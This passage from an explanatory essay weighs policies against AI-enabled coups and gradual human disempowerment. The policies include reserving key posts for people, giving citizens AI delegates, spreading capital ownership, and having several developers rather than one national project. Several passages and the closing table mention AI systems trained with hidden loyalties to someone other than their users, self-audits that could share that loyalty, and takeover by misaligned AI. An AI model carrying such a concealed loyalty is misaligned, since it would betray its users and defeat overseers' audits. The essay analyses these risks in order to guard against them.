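Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that the law should require some sharing of access to AI models. An evaluation organisation with only human staff would struggle to check systems that millions of automated researchers had built. Even with equal access to a model, people might still be very unequal if one group had most of the chips. For example, a parliamentary committee with enough chips to run ten copies of an AI adviser would be poorly placed to scrutinise a president who could run a million.

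Wide access to advanced AI can directly conflict with preventing gradual disempowerment. Forethought wants AI's strategic and other general intellectual abilities to be public because a leader with exclusive access could use them to win elections or manipulate allies. But according to Forethought, the same systems could automate the work of civil servants, lawyers and lobbyists. Wide access therefore weakens a would-be ruler but also intensifies the competition that displaces people.

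Governments can reduce the conflict by treating access for oversight separately from access for business. Giving an auditor or an opposition party the best available model doesn't force any insurer to dismiss its staff. A government could give overseers access on the day a model is ready, then limit how quickly ministries and companies hand decisions to it. This would slow adoption without leaving the executives as the only people with good advice.

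### Keeping people in the posts that matter

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to limit AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may do alone in some fields, and stop AI systems from owning property. Higher taxes on AI revenue could support people's incomes and subsidise human work in important sectors. Social norms could discourage excessive reliance on AI.

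Some of these limits would also help prevent coups. Davidson says that a leader whose staff use AI still needs the staff, but that the danger rises sharply once AI can replace them completely. A law that kept human soldiers, judges and police officers in their posts would preserve both their influence and their ability to refuse illegal orders. Forethought makes two suggestions that would also reduce both risks. The first is that employees should keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. The second, which is more speculative, is that countries could forbid the use of autonomous weapons against their own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

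Of the measures considered here, reserving such posts for people has the clearest case for lowering both risks. Yet Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. Countries have a similar incentive. If some keep people in charge and others don't, the most powerful economies may end up as those whose citizens have the least influence.

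A company can evade a rule that requires people to approve AI decisions while appearing to follow it. A clerk who must approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The company can truthfully say that a person approves every decision, but the clerk has almost no influence and would probably miss an order that was part of a coup. Reviewers therefore need enough time to understand each decision and the authority to reject it.

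Keeping people in their jobs across a whole economy would be expensive. It might be affordable in the few institutions that can arrest, imprison or kill people, and anyone trying to seize power would need most of those institutions. Armies would be the hardest case, because a foreign rival might gain an advantage by removing people from its own army.

In addition to limits, Kulveit and colleagues propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, legal and scientific work that people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Faster procedures would help a legislature respond in time to a company that was pulling ahead, but they could also help an elected leader remove checks on his power. Kulveit and colleagues add that more direct democracy would not necessarily serve people better in the long run, because it would make the state more vulnerable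 to harmful changes in culture. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### An AI representative for every citizen

One proposal would defend human influence by giving each person an AI delegate. The delegate would argue faithfully for that person's interests and be capable enough to keep up with the systems replacing people. If a city planned to close a clinic, for example, a patient's delegate could read the plan that evening, work out how the closure would affect her, and negotiate a joint objection with other patients' delegates. At present, only organisations with paid staff can do this routinely.

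AI delegates could reduce both risks. They would help people take part in decisions that move too quickly for them to follow alone. They would also give millions of people strategic advice, making it harder for a would-be ruler to outwit them all.

The makers of AI delegates would gain a great deal of influence. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that human agents owe their clients loyalty, so they can't secretly profit from their position. The paper concludes that AI agents should be loyal to their users except when this would break the law. It also shows how a developer can interfere with that loyalty by training an agent to follow the developer's own idea of what is harmless, at the user's expense. If three companies supplied the delegates for a country of 100 million people, a small change in one company's training could influence more citizens than a political party does. Delegates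 would then be an excellent place to hide a loyalty to someone other than the user. They would need independent audits and several suppliers, and people would need to be able to switch suppliers easily.

Delegates would also differ in power. A billionaire could pay for a thousand times as much computing power as a pensioner could, unless the public paid for everyone's delegate or the law capped how much anyone could use.

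It is also unclear what AI delegates would bargain with once AI had made strikes harmless, since good arguments would not replace the threat of stopping work. Delegates could help people use the votes and property they still have, so people would benefit most from getting delegates early. Someone who always accepts her delegate's advice may also gradually stop forming her own opinions, and so lose influence to the system that was supposed to protect it.

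### Wider ownership of capital

If AI takes over most work, people could live on income from property. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century. If AI did all the work and all income went to the owners of capital, people who now live on wages would have to own about 60% of the capital to keep their share of income.

The same income could come from the state, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the government, rather than the economy, would then bear the burden of protecting people. If the government became the main source of citizens' income, it would have economic power over them at the same time that it needed them less.

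Shares offer somewhat better protection against that power. A government could stop payments to a rebellious region within a day, perhaps without a new law. Confiscating the region's shares would alarm other owners and give courts a clear reason to object. But this protection still depends on the state's willingness to enforce property rights.

Broad ownership would also make it harder for a few thousand people to become so rich that they controlled politics. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could be wealthy and still gradually lose influence over the economy. If everyone in a country of 100 million held equal shares, each person would have only a hundred-millionth of the citizens' shareholder votes, and most people would not study the company accounts before voting.

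A public investment fund could vote its shares in AI companies on everyone's behalf, but it might become very powerful. If one fund held 60% of the shares in every AI company, its managers could choose all the companies' boards, and a president who controlled the fund would control the companies without using force. Dividing the shares among many independent funds would reduce this danger. So would letting citizens' AI delegates cast the votes, provided the delegates were trustworthy.

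Wider ownership of AI companies would protect people's incomes better than their influence, because it would also change what they wanted. People who lived on dividends from these companies would profit whenever the companies replaced more workers, and they might join the pro-expansion bloc that Jedlička imagines.

### Several developers or a single project

Many of these measures depend on how many organisations build frontier AI. If only one does, armies can't buy from several independent suppliers, and auditors can't compare different developers' models. Several developers, however, will compete unless somebody restrains them, and people seeking power would want to capture any position that can restrain them all.

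One option is to keep several developers and limit how they compete. Their systems could check one another's work in armies and ministries. To seize power, the leaders of several companies would have to conspire, which Davidson thinks is much less likely than one leader trying it alone. Rules that apply to every company would reserve certain posts for people and tax AI revenue, so no company would lose business to a domestic rival by obeying them. Karpf observes that regulations shape what markets reward, which suggests that countries can change how companies compete.

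A regulator would have to enforce the limits, but Davidson distinguishes setting limits from giving orders. A government that forbids a few clearly dangerous uses leaves everyone free to use AI for anything else, and it can't use that power to make the systems attack its opponents. Controlling the regulator would therefore be less useful to a would-be ruler than controlling the AI directly, though the regulator could still favour one company by enforcing the rules selectively.

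Having several developers with limits on competition might work within a country, or among close allies, and still fail in the world as a whole, because it is harder to see how this arrangement could deal with competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI will succeed only if countries coordinate while the pressure on them grows. A country that limited AI alone might fall behind and abandon its limits. An authority strong enough to enforce the same limits everywhere could prevent that, but anyone who captured it would gain more power than by capturing any national government.

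The alternative is a single project under representative control. It could proceed slowly, spend more on safety, and focus its security effort on protecting one set of models from theft. If its government decided which work AI should do, companies would not have to replace people just because their competitors had. Forethought accepts that a single project would have safety and security benefits, but advises against one unless other risks make it necessary.

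If a government built a government-led AI project anyway, Forethought would want strong protection against a coup. The project should be a partnership with companies rather than a nationalised industry, and several organisations should sell access to its models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee it. No official should be able to make major decisions alone, and nobody should be able to use the project's AI for a political party's benefit. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as an example of countries sharing control. Britain and the United States promised in it not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent.

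The project's overseers might be unable to tell whether its AI had hidden loyalties, because nobody outside the project would know as much as its own staff about hiding or detecting them. If the project audited itself, the AI doing the audit might share the same loyalty. Every ministry and military unit would also depend on the same supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect them all. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models.

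A legislature can dismiss the project's director only if the director and the security forces accept its authority. Representative control also assumes that the public can still influence its representatives, and gradual disempowerment could leave legislators with less and less reason to use their power on the public's behalf.

If coups and gradual disempowerment are the main concerns, it is safer to start with several developers. A government could merge them later if competition became too dangerous, but breaking up a single project would be much harder once its leaders had far better AI than anyone else. Someone who thought a race would probably end in a takeover by misaligned AI might reasonably accept the risk of a single project.

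### The measures compared

In the table, a dagger (†) marks answers supported only by argument. The others have some support from history or recent practice, but none of that experience involves AI that could replace a government's entire staff.

| Measure | Does it make a seizure less likely? | Does it make gradual loss less likely? | Could it make either more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against misuse and law-following AI | Yes, if they come before AI runs armies and ministries † | Hardly, since replacing people is usually legal † | Yes, if interpreters of the law gain too much power or governments automate sooner † |
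| Audits for secret loyalties | Yes, if auditors can keep up with developers † | No † | Only through false reassurance † |
| Evaluators inside companies | Somewhat; METR found an acceleration that outsiders might have missed | Hardly, since they don't see how customers use AI † | Only through false reassurance † |
| Several suppliers for critical uses | Yes, unless one supplier's systems are enough for a coup † | No † | Yes, because one of several suppliers is more likely to be corrupt † |
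| Shared access to the best AI | Yes, if overseers also have enough chips † | Somewhat, if people use it to defend their interests † | Yes, because wide commercial access speeds up the replacement of people † |
| Posts reserved for people | Yes; coups have needed many people's cooperation | Yes, at least for a time † | Possibly, if countries that do this fall behind † |
| AI representatives for citizens | Somewhat † | Somewhat, while people still have votes and property to bargain with † | Yes, if a few suppliers can influence millions of people † |
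| Income from the state | No † | It protects incomes only if rulers choose to pay, as the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows | Yes, because the state gains power over citizens † |
| Wider ownership of capital | Somewhat, by limiting extreme wealth † | It protects incomes better than influence † | Yes, if one fund controls the shares † |
| Several developers with limits on competition | Yes, because several leaders would have to conspire † | Yes, where the limits bind every competitor † | Yes, if enforcing the limits worldwide requires a powerful central authority † |
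| A single project under representative control | No † | Possibly, by ending domestic competition † | Yes, it makes a seizure more likely † |
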